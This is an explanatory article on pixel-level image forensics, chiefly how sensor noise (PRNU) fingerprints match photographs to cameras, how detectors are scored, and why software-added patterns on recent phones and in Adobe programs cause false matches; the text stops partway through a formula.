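# Low-level detectors of image manipulation and their arms race with forgers

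## How images come to carry traces of their making

Digital image forensics is the study of which device recorded a picture file, what software processed it, and whether anyone changed what it shows. Police, intelligence services, courts and news organisations use it when a photograph has to serve as evidence. Some methods examine the scene, for instance by checking whether the shading on two faces fits a single light source.

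Low-level detectors search pixel values for traces, which are statistical regularities that a camera, a file format or an editing step leaves in an image. Most are too faint to see. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, consider this search for traces by far the best-researched approach to the subject. Forgers have learned to erase or imitate many traces, and researchers have responded with new detectors. Farid, in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, an early overview of the field, called such an arms race "somewhat inevitable".

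### From lens to file

A photograph picks up its first trace before the light reaches the sensor. Glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so the red, green and blue versions of a scene land on the sensor at slightly different sizes. The effect, lateral chromatic aberration, appears as coloured fringes along edges, mostly far from the centre of the frame. Farid gives the horizontal position of a point in the red version as

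$$x_r = \alpha (x_g - x_0) + x_0,$$

where $x_g$ is its position in the green version, $x_0$ the centre of the distortion and $\alpha$ a number close to 1. With $\alpha = 1.001$, a point 2,000 pixels from the centre shifts by 2 pixels, and a point 100 pixels away by a tenth of a pixel. An object that a forger moves across the frame therefore keeps a fringe that belongs to its old position.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, normally one per pixel, that turn light into electric charge. Light arrives in discrete photons, so a pixel's reading fluctuates from one exposure to the next even under constant light. At this stage the noise variance is a linear function of the noise-free brightness $u$, given by $\sigma^2 = A + Bu$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants, as Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*.

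Another part of the noise stays the same from picture to picture. Pixels differ a little in size and in the evenness of their silicon, so some always respond slightly more strongly than their neighbours. This fixed pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Fridrich's *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* gives the sensor's output under light $I$ as $I + IK$, where $K$ holds one small factor for each pixel. A pixel with $K = 0.005$ registers 128.64 under light worth 128 grey levels. The pattern differs even between two cameras of the same model, so analysts can use it to match a photograph to a single device.

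A photodiode measures the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of coloured filters. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a tile of two by two pixels with two green filters, one red and one blue. Each pixel records one of its three colour values, and the camera computes the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates, as Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mobile Computational Photography*. An estimated value is a weighted average of its neighbours and so resembles them more than a measured value does. Because the mosaic repeats every two pixels, this pattern of resemblance does too, across the whole image. Many flatbed scanners have no such mosaic, so the absence of the pattern can reveal that an image was scanned.

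A processing chip then adjusts the picture for viewing. White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own constant, so that white objects look white. A tone curve (gamma correction) brightens the dark areas. The chip also denoises and sharpens the picture, with each manufacturer tuning its own settings. These steps all change the noise. Bammey and colleagues tracked it through the pipeline of a Canon camera. Demosaicing correlated the noise at neighbouring pixels, white balance raised it by a different amount in each channel, and after gamma correction it no longer rose steadily with brightness.

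Most phones take a burst of frames and merge them. Google's HDR+ method merges two to eight frames, tile by tile, and uses a single frame where it cannot align the others. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the noise can then vary in strength across the merged frame, and the phone has to even it out afterwards. Uneven noise is therefore a weaker sign of pasting in a phone picture than in a single exposure.

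JPEG compression comes last. The camera divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40, and the original value is lost. The step sizes form a table that varies between manufacturers and programs, and the block boundaries leave a faint grid with lines eight pixels apart.

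Editing a file leaves further traces. Saving it compresses it again, and resizing or rotating it interpolates its pixels again; both leave periodic patterns. Changing the brightness also leaves a trace. Suppose an editor applies the curve $y = 255\,(x/255)^{0.6}$ to a picture with grey levels from 0 to 255 and rounds the results. Level 0 stays 0, level 1 becomes 9, level 2 becomes 14 and level 3 becomes 18. No pixel can now have a value from 1 to 8, or from 10 to 13, while at the bright end some neighbouring levels merge into one. A count of pixels at each level therefore shows gaps and spikes that an untouched photograph seldom has. A later JPEG save smooths over the gaps. Bammey, Colom and colleagues note in *How to Reconstruct the History of a Digital Image* that later operations can alter or erase the traces of any earlier step, and that forgers sometimes mask them on purpose.

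### Subtracting the picture

Most of these traces are tiny next to the picture itself. Fridrich puts the average energy of the PRNU pattern in a flat mid-grey image at 0.5, which corresponds to a typical swing of about 0.7 of one grey level. The edge of a window frame can jump by a hundred. Many detectors therefore begin by subtracting the picture. Let $I$ be the image and $F$ a denoising filter, a procedure that smooths away fine irregular variation. The noise residual is

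$$W = I - F(I),$$

that is, what remains of the image after subtraction of its denoised copy.

A short row of pixels running from a dark wall into a bright window can show the effect. Here $F$ is a median filter of width three, which replaces each value with the middle value among itself and its two neighbours. The two end pixels are left out because each has only one neighbour. Fridrich uses a three-by-three version on full images, along with a more elaborate wavelet filter.

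| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 50 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 120 | 122 | 119 | 121 |
| $F(I)$ | – | 50 | 51 | 51 | 120 | 120 | 121 | – |
| $W$ | – | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | – |

The residual no longer contains the jump of 69 levels between wall and window, but it keeps the fluctuation of two levels. This helps because a detector finds a weak pattern by adding up, over many pixels, how well the data fit it, and scene content interferes with that sum. The raw values in the row spread over 73 levels and the residual over 4, so the detector needs far fewer pixels to find the same faint pattern.

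However, the subtraction always leaves some of the scene in the residual. If a thin bright wire hangs in front of the wall, the row might read 50, 52, 90, 51, 49. The filter returns 52 for the middle pixel and leaves a residual of 38, nearly all of it from the wire. These leftovers are largest around edges and in textured areas, where they can hide the trace. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same subtraction on phones as recent as the iPhone 17 Pro Max, although manufacturers' processing can now alter or suppress the sensor's pattern before the file is saved.

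### What forgers change and what detectors report

Splicing pastes material from one image into another. Copy-move duplicates a region within an image, often to hide a person or object by covering it with background. Inpainting fills a selected region with newly generated content. Retouching adjusts what is already there, for example by blurring a blemish or raising the contrast in one corner.

These operations disturb the traces in different ways. A spliced face carries the noise, demosaicing and compression traces of its own camera. A copied patch of grass comes from the same camera as the rest of the image, but its traces usually don't align with those around it. Bammey and colleagues explain that its colour mosaic lines up only if the patch moved by an even number of pixels both across and down, and its JPEG grid only if it moved by multiples of eight. For a random move, the chances are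 one in 4 and one in 64. Newly generated content never passed through the sensor.

Detectors do one of three jobs. Source identification determines whether an image came from a camera, a scanner or rendering software, or more specifically which camera model or individual device produced it. Whole-image detection gives a single verdict or score for the file. Localisation marks which pixels someone altered. The jobs overlap, since an analyst who knows the camera can check each region for that camera's traces.

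Inconsistency between regions of an image is hard to interpret, because a clear sky and a brick wall have different statistics even in a single exposure. In 2016 Böhme and Kirchner knew of no detector that reliably distinguished inconsistencies caused by splicing from the ordinary differences within an authentic image.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 innocent photographs and 80 of 100 forged ones, its false positive rate is 5% and its true positive rate is 80%. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how rare forgeries are. Among 10,000 photographs that include 100 forgeries, the same detector would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about six alarms in seven would be wrong. Loison and colleagues report their results at a 5% false positive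 rate because their dataset is small, but they call that rate too high for operational forensic work.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three forgeries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three innocent images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the forgery scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A good AUC does not guarantee a good threshold. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.89, but a user who kept the threshold at 0.5 would catch none of the forgeries.

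Localisation needs a measure of overlap between the marked region and the altered one. The usual choice is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts altered pixels that the map marks, $FP$ innocent pixels that it marks, and $FN$ altered pixels that it misses. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels contains an altered region of 200, and the map marks 300 pixels, 150 of them inside the region. Then $TP = 150$, $FP = 150$, $FN = 50$, and $F_1 = 300/500 = 0.6$. The map classifies 98% of all pixels correctly, which means little, because an empty map would do exactly as well.

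Some researchers instead report intersection over union, $TP/(TP + FP + FN)$, which is 0.43 here. For comparison, *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine public localisers on everyday photographs in which AI editors had replaced one object with another plausible one. The localisers' average scores across the three photo collections were between 0.02 and 0.27.

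AUC is a poor measure here because so few pixels are altered, so *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) reports only F1. The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. In *OCBI* (2026), the localisation network had a higher F1 than its baseline on all five test sets but a lower average AUC.

F1 and overlap are useless on an untouched image, because $TP$ is always zero. *DINO-FIL* (2026), which presents a localiser for inpainting, therefore measures false alarms on untouched photographs separately, using both the share of pixels wrongly marked and the share of images with no marked pixels. These measures can differ greatly. A localiser that marks one pixel in a hundred on every untouched photograph has a pixel-level false positive rate of 1%, but it has wrongly flagged every photograph.

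### Processed images, counterfeit images and hostile ones

Detection of this kind is passive, meaning that it uses only what the received image happens to contain. Proactive schemes insert evidence on purpose, such as a watermark, which is a hidden signal that a device or program adds to the pixels for a later check. *ReliaGuard* (2026), a recent example, is a watermark used both to attribute an image and to locate edits. The drawback, as Farid notes, is that someone must insert the mark at the time of recording, which limits the method to specially equipped cameras. Passive detection needs no such cooperation and so applies to any picture. Its weakness is that forensic traces, in the words of Böhme and Kirchner, "emerge as side effects of other processing", so nobody designed them to last or to resist imitation.

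*Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) supplies the standard vocabulary for the contest. An image is original if it has not been processed since it was captured. It is authentic if it still validly represents the scene, and a counterfeit if it does not. Any processing that changes an image destroys its originality, but a photograph shrunk for email remains authentic.

Whether processing is acceptable depends on context. Böhme and Kirchner give the example of a judge in a traffic case, who may well accept JPEG files that a driver emailed to an insurer. If the driver claims that the files are the untouched raw originals, JPEG artefacts in them become grounds for suspicion. Processing inside a modern camera can also produce results very similar to those of later editing, which makes the two hard to distinguish. Böhme and Kirchner acknowledge a further limitation, which is that a photograph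 of a printed doctored picture counts as original under the definitions.

Counter-forensics refers to techniques that remove or fake the traces on which detectors rely. An attack succeeds if it changes the detector's decision, leaves the meaning of the image intact, and the forger has enough computing power to find it. A detector's robustness is its reliability after legitimate processing such as resizing or recompression, while its security is its reliability against a person who deliberately hides the manipulation.

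A detector that still works after strong JPEG compression is robust to JPEG but not necessarily secure, because a forger who knows the test can adjust exactly the values it measures. Security does require robustness, since forgers can also recompress images. Böhme and Kirchner observed in 2012 that most researchers evaluated new detectors only by measuring how much performance fell as JPEG quality decreased, which indicates average reliability but not reliability against a determined adversary.

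A forger cares about what the picture shows. Bammey and colleagues write that an image's meaning is usually "the purpose and not the means of a forgery". Traces, however, are side effects of how the pixel values were produced. A genuine photograph that a messaging app has shrunk and recompressed carries signs of processing, while a doctored one may carry none that a given test can find. The central questions are therefore what the presence or absence of a trace can establish about a picture, and how long traces stay useful once forgers know where to look.

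## Matching a photograph to a camera by its sensor noise

Unlike most traces, PRNU identifies an individual device and not just a camera model. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, dates this use to 2005, when Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan showed that PRNU could link a picture to the camera that took it. The analyst estimates the camera's noise pattern from several of its pictures, then tests whether the noise of the photograph in question contains the same pattern.

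### A faint pattern that grows with the light

Because PRNU multiplies the light, its effect grows with brightness. A pixel with a factor $K$ of 0.005 reads half a percent too high at any brightness, which is a tenth of a grey level at brightness 20 and a full level at 200.

Sensors have other fixed defects as well. Heat frees some electrons even in complete darkness, and Fridrich writes the full output of a sensor as

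$$Y = I + IK + \tau D + c + \Theta.$$

Here $I$ is the light, $D$ the pattern of electrons freed by heat, $\tau$ a number that grows with temperature, exposure time and the camera's ISO setting, $c$ a fixed offset for each pixel, and $\Theta$ the random noise that changes with every exposure. Extreme values of $D$ and $c$ show up as hot pixels and stuck pixels. Kurosawa used such pixels in 1999 to identify video cameras, but only for clips with some dark frames. PRNU is present in ordinary pictures and disappears only where the scene is nearly black or so bright that all the pixels record the same maximum.

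In these terms the noise residual, the image minus its denoised copy, is

$$W = IK + \Xi,$$

where $\Xi$ lumps together everything except the PRNU, including whatever scene content the filter failed to remove.

This formula describes light on a sensor, but the analyst usually has a finished file. Fridrich (2009), in *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, a report to the US Air Force, shows why the multiplier survives the tone curve, which raises the sensor value to a power $\gamma$ of about 0.45. For small $K$, $(1+K)^\gamma$ is almost exactly $1 + \gamma K$, so a $K$ of 0.005 becomes 0.00225. The pattern gets weaker but keeps its shape, and the analyst can treat $\gamma K$ as the new $K$.

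To measure the strength of the pattern, Fridrich averaged 120 pictures from one Canon G2, a four-megapixel camera, each with a mean brightness of 128. The random noise largely cancelled, leaving a variance of 0.5. The pattern therefore typically shifts a pixel by 0.7 of a grey level, or about 0.55% of the brightness. Some camera models have much stronger patterns than others. The noise in a single residual is several times larger than the pattern. If that noise has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, its variance is 9, eighteen times that of the pattern.

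### Estimating the fingerprint from several pictures

The random noise changes from one picture to the next and $K$ does not, so averaging brings $K$ out. Suppose the analyst has $d$ pictures from the camera. Dividing each residual by the brightness gives

$$\frac{W_k}{I_k} = K + \frac{\Xi_k}{I_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d.$$

Every picture thus yields its own noisy reading of $K$ at each pixel. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reading from picture $k$ has an error of about $\sigma / I_k$, and bright pictures give better readings than dark ones. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable. Here it is the value that minimises

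$$\sum_k I_k^2 \left( \frac{W_k}{I_k} - K \right)^2,$$

in which each squared error has a weight of $I_k^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives

$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_k I_k W_k}{\sum_k I_k^2}.$$

At a given pixel, a picture with brightness 200 counts 25 times as much as one with brightness 40. The variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2 / \sum_k I_k^2$, so it is inversely proportional to the number of pictures when they are equally bright. Under this model, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

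With a brightness of 128 and noise of 3 grey levels, a single reading has a typical error of 0.023, four times the typical size of $K$ itself. Averaging $d$ pictures divides the error variance by $d$, so the correlation between the estimate and the true pattern is $1/\sqrt{1 + 18/d}$.

| Pictures used | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of $\hat{K}$ with $K$ | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

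After a few dozen pictures, adding more improves the estimate of a camera's noise pattern less. Fridrich found that 20 to 50 ordinary photographs give a good estimate, depending on the camera, and that about half as many are enough if they show only sky. The ideal subject is a bright, cloudy sky out of focus, because it has no edges or texture to leak into the residual. The analyst does not need the camera, only pictures known to have come from it. Video compression destroys so much fine detail that a good estimate from video takes thousands of frames.

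### Removing what other cameras share

An estimate made this way contains every pattern that recurs in the camera's pictures, including some that are not unique to its sensor. Demosaicing, JPEG blocks and the circuits that read out the charge leave regular patterns that other cameras of the same model share. If these non-unique artefacts stay in the estimate, the fingerprints of two different cameras resemble each other slightly and the false positive rate rises.

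Most of the artefacts run along rows and columns. The analyst splits $\hat{K}$ into four interleaved grids, one for each position in the two-by-two colour tile, and in each grid subtracts every row's average from that row, then does the same for the columns. Suppose the readout circuit makes one row 0.002 too sensitive. Over 1,000 pixels the random factors average out to about 0.0002, so the row's average is close to 0.002. Subtracting it removes the stripe and barely changes the fingerprint. The analyst treats the four grids separately because red and green pixels alternate along a row, and subtracting one average for the whole row would leave any regular difference between the colours in place.

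Some regular patterns survive this step. The analyst finds them by taking the Fourier transform of the fingerprint, which expresses it as a sum of waves. A random pattern has roughly the same strength at every frequency, so regular patterns show up as peaks at a few frequencies. A Wiener filter estimates the excess above the random level at each frequency, and the analyst subtracts it. Fridrich keeps the removed part, which she calls the linear pattern, because it can reveal the camera's model or brand.

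The cleaning does not remove every shared pattern. Kirchner mentions false matches caused by lens correction, where the camera warps each picture to straighten lines that the lens has bent. Enhancement software on recent phones has made this problem worse.

### Turning a resemblance into a score

The analyst then computes the correlation between the residual $W$ of the questioned photograph and the pattern $I\hat{K}$ expected from the cleaned fingerprint. In the example above, a fingerprint from fifty pictures and one new picture at brightness 128 would give a correlation of $0.23 \times 0.86 \approx 0.20$. This is about 400 times the chance correlation between unrelated noise patterns with four million pixels, which is about $1/\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000} = 0.0005$.

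The analyst then slides the fingerprint across the residual and computes the correlation $\rho(s)$ at every shift $s$. If the photograph came from the camera, one shift gives a sharp peak. All the others show how large a correlation chance produces for this particular pair. Peak-to-correlation energy compares the two:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho(s_{\text{peak}})^2}{\text{average of } \rho(s)^2 \text{ over shifts away from the peak}}.$$

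The average leaves out a small neighbourhood of the peak, usually 11 by 11 shifts. A PCE of 60 means that the peak is $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ times the typical background value. In a four-megapixel image, that is a correlation of only 0.004. The background comes from the same pair of images, so one threshold can serve for many different sensors. Kirchner gives this as the reason for preferring PCE to plain correlation.

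The threshold follows from the false positive rate that the analyst will accept. When fingerprint and photograph do not match, the correlations at different shifts behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Let $Q(x)$ be the chance that such a draw exceeds $x$ standard deviations. If the analyst tries $\ell$ positions and uses a threshold $\tau$, the chance of at least one false peak is

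$$P = 1 - \left(1 - Q(\sqrt{\tau})\right)^{\ell} \approx \ell\, Q(\sqrt{\tau}).$$

Suppose the analyst accepts one false match in 100,000 comparisons. If nobody has cropped or resized the picture, there is only one position to try, and a PCE threshold of about 18 is enough. With a million positions, each may produce a false peak only once in $10^{11}$ trials, which requires 6.7 standard deviations, or a PCE of 45. With seventy million, the threshold is about 53. A wider search thus raises the threshold relatively little, though it takes a good deal more computing time.

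### Cropped and resized photographs

The test compares pixels one by one, so the residual and the fingerprint have to line up. The shifts already take care of cropping. For resizing, Fridrich tries a list of scales

$$r_k = \frac{1}{1 + 0.005\,k}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

enlarges the residual by $1/r_k$ each time, and looks for a peak over all the shifts that a crop could have produced. Going down to half size takes about 200 steps. There is no shortcut in which the score guides the search uphill, because it looks like pure noise until the scale is almost exactly right. Kirchner adds that the analyst should repeat a failed test with one of the images turned by 180 degrees, in case someone held the camera upside down.

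A successful search also reveals how much of the frame someone cropped and how much they shrank the rest. Fridrich used this to measure the digital zoom of a Canon S2, which crops the middle of the frame and enlarges it. Based on the camera's display, she expected enlargements of 2, 2.5, 3.08 and 4 times. The fingerprint gave 2.025, 2.53, 3.12 and 4, which the manual did not list.

Resizing weakens the match more than cropping does, mainly when the photograph is also compressed. Fridrich estimated a fingerprint for the Canon G2 from 30 pictures of blue sky and tested it on five photographs. These are the PCE scores for the easiest photograph, which has large bright and flat areas, and the hardest, which has texture all over. JPEG quality 60 is strong compression.

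| Scale | Saved as | Flat, bright picture | Textured picture | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | uncompressed | 68,003 | 2,964 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | JPEG quality 60 | 1,778 | 461 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 | uncompressed | 24,767 | 487 | 53.5 |
| 0.5 | JPEG quality 60 | 144 | 58 | 53.5 |
| 0.3 | uncompressed | 777 | 27 | 55.9 |
| 0.3 | JPEG quality 60 | 35 | 35 | 55.9 |

Without compression, four of the five photographs scored higher at half scale than when cropped to half their width and height. At JPEG quality 60, the crops scored between 398 and 1,322, while the scaled versions scored between 50 and 144. Even crops to 30% of the width and height stayed above 130 at that quality. A screenshot of part of a photograph is therefore often easier to trace than a small, heavily compressed copy of the whole.

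Zoom cameras that straighten lines in software move pixels by different amounts at different focal lengths. Goljan and Fridrich handled this by searching over one extra parameter. Matching is much harder for phones that stabilise video or merge several frames, because they can shift each part of the picture separately.

### How often the method errs

The first tests were small. Binghamton University, where the method originated, reported that Fridrich's laboratory had matched all 2,700 pictures from nine cameras to the right camera. Khanna, Mikkilineni and Delp (2009), in *Forensic Camera Classification*, tested the approach independently and came close to 100% accuracy.

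In a harsher test, Fridrich took 720 photographs that the Canon G2 had produced over four years, cropped each by a random amount of up to half its width and height, shrank it by a random factor down to one half, and compressed it at JPEG quality 85. With the threshold set for one false match in 100,000, the search missed two photographs, both highly textured. She put 915 photographs from more than 100 other cameras through the same processing. None matched, and the highest score was 42.5. But 915 comparisons are too few to confirm a rate of one in 100,000, which Fridrich noted would take millions of images.

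*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), by Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler, examined 1,024,050 Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras of 150 models, without searching for crops or changes of scale. At a peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) threshold of 60, the test missed 2.4% of the true matches and had a false positive rate of $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one in 42,000. Kirchner attributes the wide use of 60 as the threshold to this result.

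The measured false positive rate is low, but it is far higher than the Gaussian theory predicts. At a single position, chance should produce a PCE above 60 about five times in $10^{15}$ trials. Searching four million positions would raise that only to two in 100 million, and the measured rate was more than a thousand times higher. Most of the errors must therefore have had a cause that the theory leaves out. Possible causes include leftover artefacts shared between cameras and photographs that Flickr users had taken with a different camera from the one on record. An expert witness should therefore quote the measured rate rather than the theoretical one.

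The risk of a false match grows with the number of cameras checked. It is one in 42,000 for a single suspect's camera. At that rate, an investigator who checks the photograph against all 6,896 fingerprints in a database has about a 15% chance of matching at least one wrong camera. A PCE threshold of 60 is also unsuitable for some material. When Fridrich compared 40-second video clips from 25 camcorders, a heavily compressed clip matched its own camcorder with a PCE of about 1,200, but a wrong camcorder reached 157. Video compression leaves a grid of 16 by 16 pixel blocks that accumulates over thousands of frames, so fingerprints from video need extra filtering and their own threshold.

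Performance also depends heavily on how many reference images are available. With only two photographs and no fingerprint, an analyst can still correlate their residuals directly to test whether they came from the same camera, but the expected correlation in the running example drops from 0.20 to 0.05. Fridrich tested this method on eight cameras, setting the threshold high enough that none of 4,800 non-matching pairs passed. Among raw images, she recognised between 91% and 100% of the matching pairs, depending on the camera. At JPEG quality 75, she still recognised all the matching pairs for two of the cameras, but only 4% for a Canon Rebel XT.

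Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025) designed *PRNU-Bench* to be difficult. It covers 126 sensors in devices from 2016 to 2024, including the iPhone 15 and the Pixel 9. They photographed one side of an office for the fingerprints and the opposite side for the tests, so that no method could succeed by recognising the scene. They also shrank the pictures and allowed only five reference pictures per sensor. The classic method ranked the right sensor first out of 76 for 29% of the photographs. Replacing its denoising filter with a neural network raised that to 59%, and adding a second network, trained to compare fingerprint and residual, raised it to 74%.

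Much of the loss comes from the test conditions, so these figures do not mean that the method has stopped working on modern cameras. On a set of 73 cameras from 2004 to 2009, again with five reference pictures, the classic method reached only 44%. With the neural denoiser and the plain correlation score, accuracy on the newer devices rose from 13% at 768 pixels a side to 59% at 1,400 pixels, and a real case would normally start from the full-size file.

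Fridrich and Goljan advised Scottish police in a child pornography case on whether a picture came from the same camera as certain others. According to Fridrich, this was the first time the technique was used in court.

### Finding the region that lost its pattern

*Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) proposed locating forgeries by looking for regions that lack the camera's noise pattern. If the pattern is present everywhere except in one patch, that patch has probably been altered. The method covers material copied from within the same photograph as well as from elsewhere, because the noise in the copied pixels does not match the pattern expected at their new position.

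In the later version that Fridrich describes, the analyst moves a square block across the image, pixel by pixel, and at each position computes the correlation $\rho_b$ between the residual in the block and the expected pattern $I\hat{K}$. A low value suggests that the fingerprint is missing. To set a threshold, the analyst correlates the fingerprint with residuals from other cameras, which shows what values occur when the fingerprint is absent. Fridrich chose the threshold so that an altered block had at most a 1% chance of passing as genuine.

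An untouched block can also score low. The pattern is weak in dark areas, because it scales with the light, and missing in saturated ones. Strong JPEG compression can erase it in flat areas, and in textured areas, scene content left in the residual masks it. In the running example, a block of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, so chance correlations are typically around $1/64 \approx 0.016$, and the 1% threshold is about 0.036. An untouched block should score about 0.20 at brightness 128 but only about 0.03 at brightness 20, where the test would wrongly flag it more often than not.

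Fridrich's answer is a predictor, a formula that estimates the correlation an untouched block should show from its average brightness, its share of pixels with almost no local variation, and its amount of texture. The analyst fits the formula to blocks from genuine pictures by the same camera, and about ten pictures are enough because each contains hundreds of blocks. A block counts as altered only if its correlation is below the threshold and an untouched block with the same measurements would fall that low in at most 1% of cases. In the example, this rules out any verdict on 64-pixel blocks darker than about 46. With 128-pixel blocks the limit drops to about 23, but the map becomes coarser.

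An unmarked area on the resulting map therefore either contains the fingerprint or is too dark or too textured for anyone to tell whether it does.

Fridrich demonstrated the method on a photograph from an Olympus C765 in which she had covered a girl with pieces of house siding copied from the background. The map located the forged region after compression at JPEG quality 75, after denoising, after a change of tone curve, and after shrinking to 60% with the scale already known. The demonstration used only one picture, with a large forged region and a good fingerprint. Kirchner, reviewing the later literature, calls the predictor's performance rather mixed and notes how little anyone has improved on it, although nearly all localisation with PRNU uses it. Taking the ISO setting into account helps, as does deciding about neighbouring blocks jointly, on the assumption that forged pixels lie together.

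Small forgeries are also hard to detect, because a block needs enough pixels for a reliable correlation. Larger blocks correlate more reliably but blur the outline of the altered region. Fridrich discards any marked region smaller than 64 by 64 pixels. That is a tenth of a percent of a four-megapixel photograph, but in a copy reduced to 640 pixels across, a region that size spans a tenth of the width and could hide a face in a group portrait.

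The analyst also needs the camera or several of its pictures for comparison, so the method does not work on a single photograph of unknown origin by itself. Kirchner therefore restricts localisation to cases where there is strong reason to believe that a particular camera took the picture. A match over the whole frame can establish this if the altered area is small. If the fingerprint is absent everywhere, the map cannot distinguish a forgery from a picture taken by another camera. A forger can also try to remove the fingerprint or plant a false one.

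Some forgeries leave the pattern intact. Fridrich gives the example of a stain recoloured to look like blood. Suppose a pixel's green value should be 100 but is 100.5 because its factor is 0.005. Recolouring multiplies the values in each colour channel by a constant. If the constant for green is 0.4, the value becomes 40.2 instead of 40, which is still half a percent too high. Neighbouring pixels keep their own relative errors in the same way, so the correlation in the block stays well above the threshold and the test misses the forgery, as long as the new colour is not too dark.

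## Shared, erased and forged camera fingerprints

A match between a photograph and a camera's sensor fingerprint is evidence of origin only if other cameras leave different patterns and nobody added the pattern afterwards. Many recent phones don't meet the first condition, because their software adds the same faint noise to pictures from different devices. A forger can also copy one camera's fingerprint into a picture taken with another.

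### High scores between different cameras

For years, researchers who tested PRNU on new devices worried mostly about missed matches. False matches seemed rare, and the 2009 Flickr test had found only about one in 42,000 comparisons. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) tested whether they were still rare. They downloaded more than 33,000 Flickr images from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, and discarded files whose software tag named an editing program. They built a fingerprint for each user from 20 to 35 pictures and compared it with pictures that other people had taken with the same model, making about 81,000 comparisons in all.

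At the usual PCE threshold of 60, many models produced few false matches or none. Others produced a great many.

| Model | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| iPhone 8 Plus | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Leica Q2 | 38% |
| Sony RX0 | 66.4% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% |

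These false matches cannot be the result of one person using two Flickr accounts. The Fujifilm camera writes its serial number into each file, so Iuliani and colleagues could confirm that the matching pictures came from different cameras. Location tags put the iPhone 11 Pro users far apart. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because pictures from the wrong camera often scored well above the median for the right one.

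Even a weak common pattern can cause a false match. Suppose the software of two cameras adds the same pattern to every picture, a seventh as strong as the PRNU. The pattern enters the comparison twice, through the photograph and through the fingerprint, so the correlation with the wrong camera is 1/49 of the correlation with the right one. In the four-megapixel example of the previous section, that is $0.20/49 \approx 0.004$. PCE is roughly the number of pixels times the squared correlation, here about 67. The usual cleaning targets stripes and regular repetitions, so it leaves most of a random-looking pattern in place.

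### Adobe's, Apple's and Samsung's patterns

In *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, Butora and Bas (2024) traced the Leica Q2's false matches largely to Adobe software rather than the camera. They collected Q2 pictures from seven sources and found false matches in five. The metadata showed that the pictures from all five had passed through Lightroom or Photoshop. When Butora and Bas correlated a residual with shifted copies of itself, they saw peaks every 128 pixels. They then developed a constant image in Lightroom and found a pattern that repeated in tiles of 128 by 128 pixels.

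Adobe staff explained that the pattern comes from dithering, a little noise added to hide visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. The bands can appear because Adobe's programs calculate with 16 bits per colour value and usually round to 8 when saving. The pattern has been in use since at least 2014.

Subtracting one standard copy of the pattern does not remove it, because Adobe's software adds the pattern before the rounding and its final form depends on the pixel values. The pattern also varies by about 10% with the computer's processor, and also with the JPEG quality. Butora and Bas estimated the average tile separately for each set of pictures and removed from every tile the part that resembled it. This eliminated the Leica's false matches. Two Nikon models with high false positive rates, the D780 and the Z50, showed no repeating pattern, and their false matches remain unexplained.

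On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches involved portrait mode, in which the phone blurs the background by software. Blurring also wipes out the noise, so the background would look oddly clean beside a sharp face. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, showed that Apple's software covers this up with artificial noise. They model a blurred region of the final picture as

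$$Z = Y' + \gamma\, g(Y')\, P + \Phi,$$

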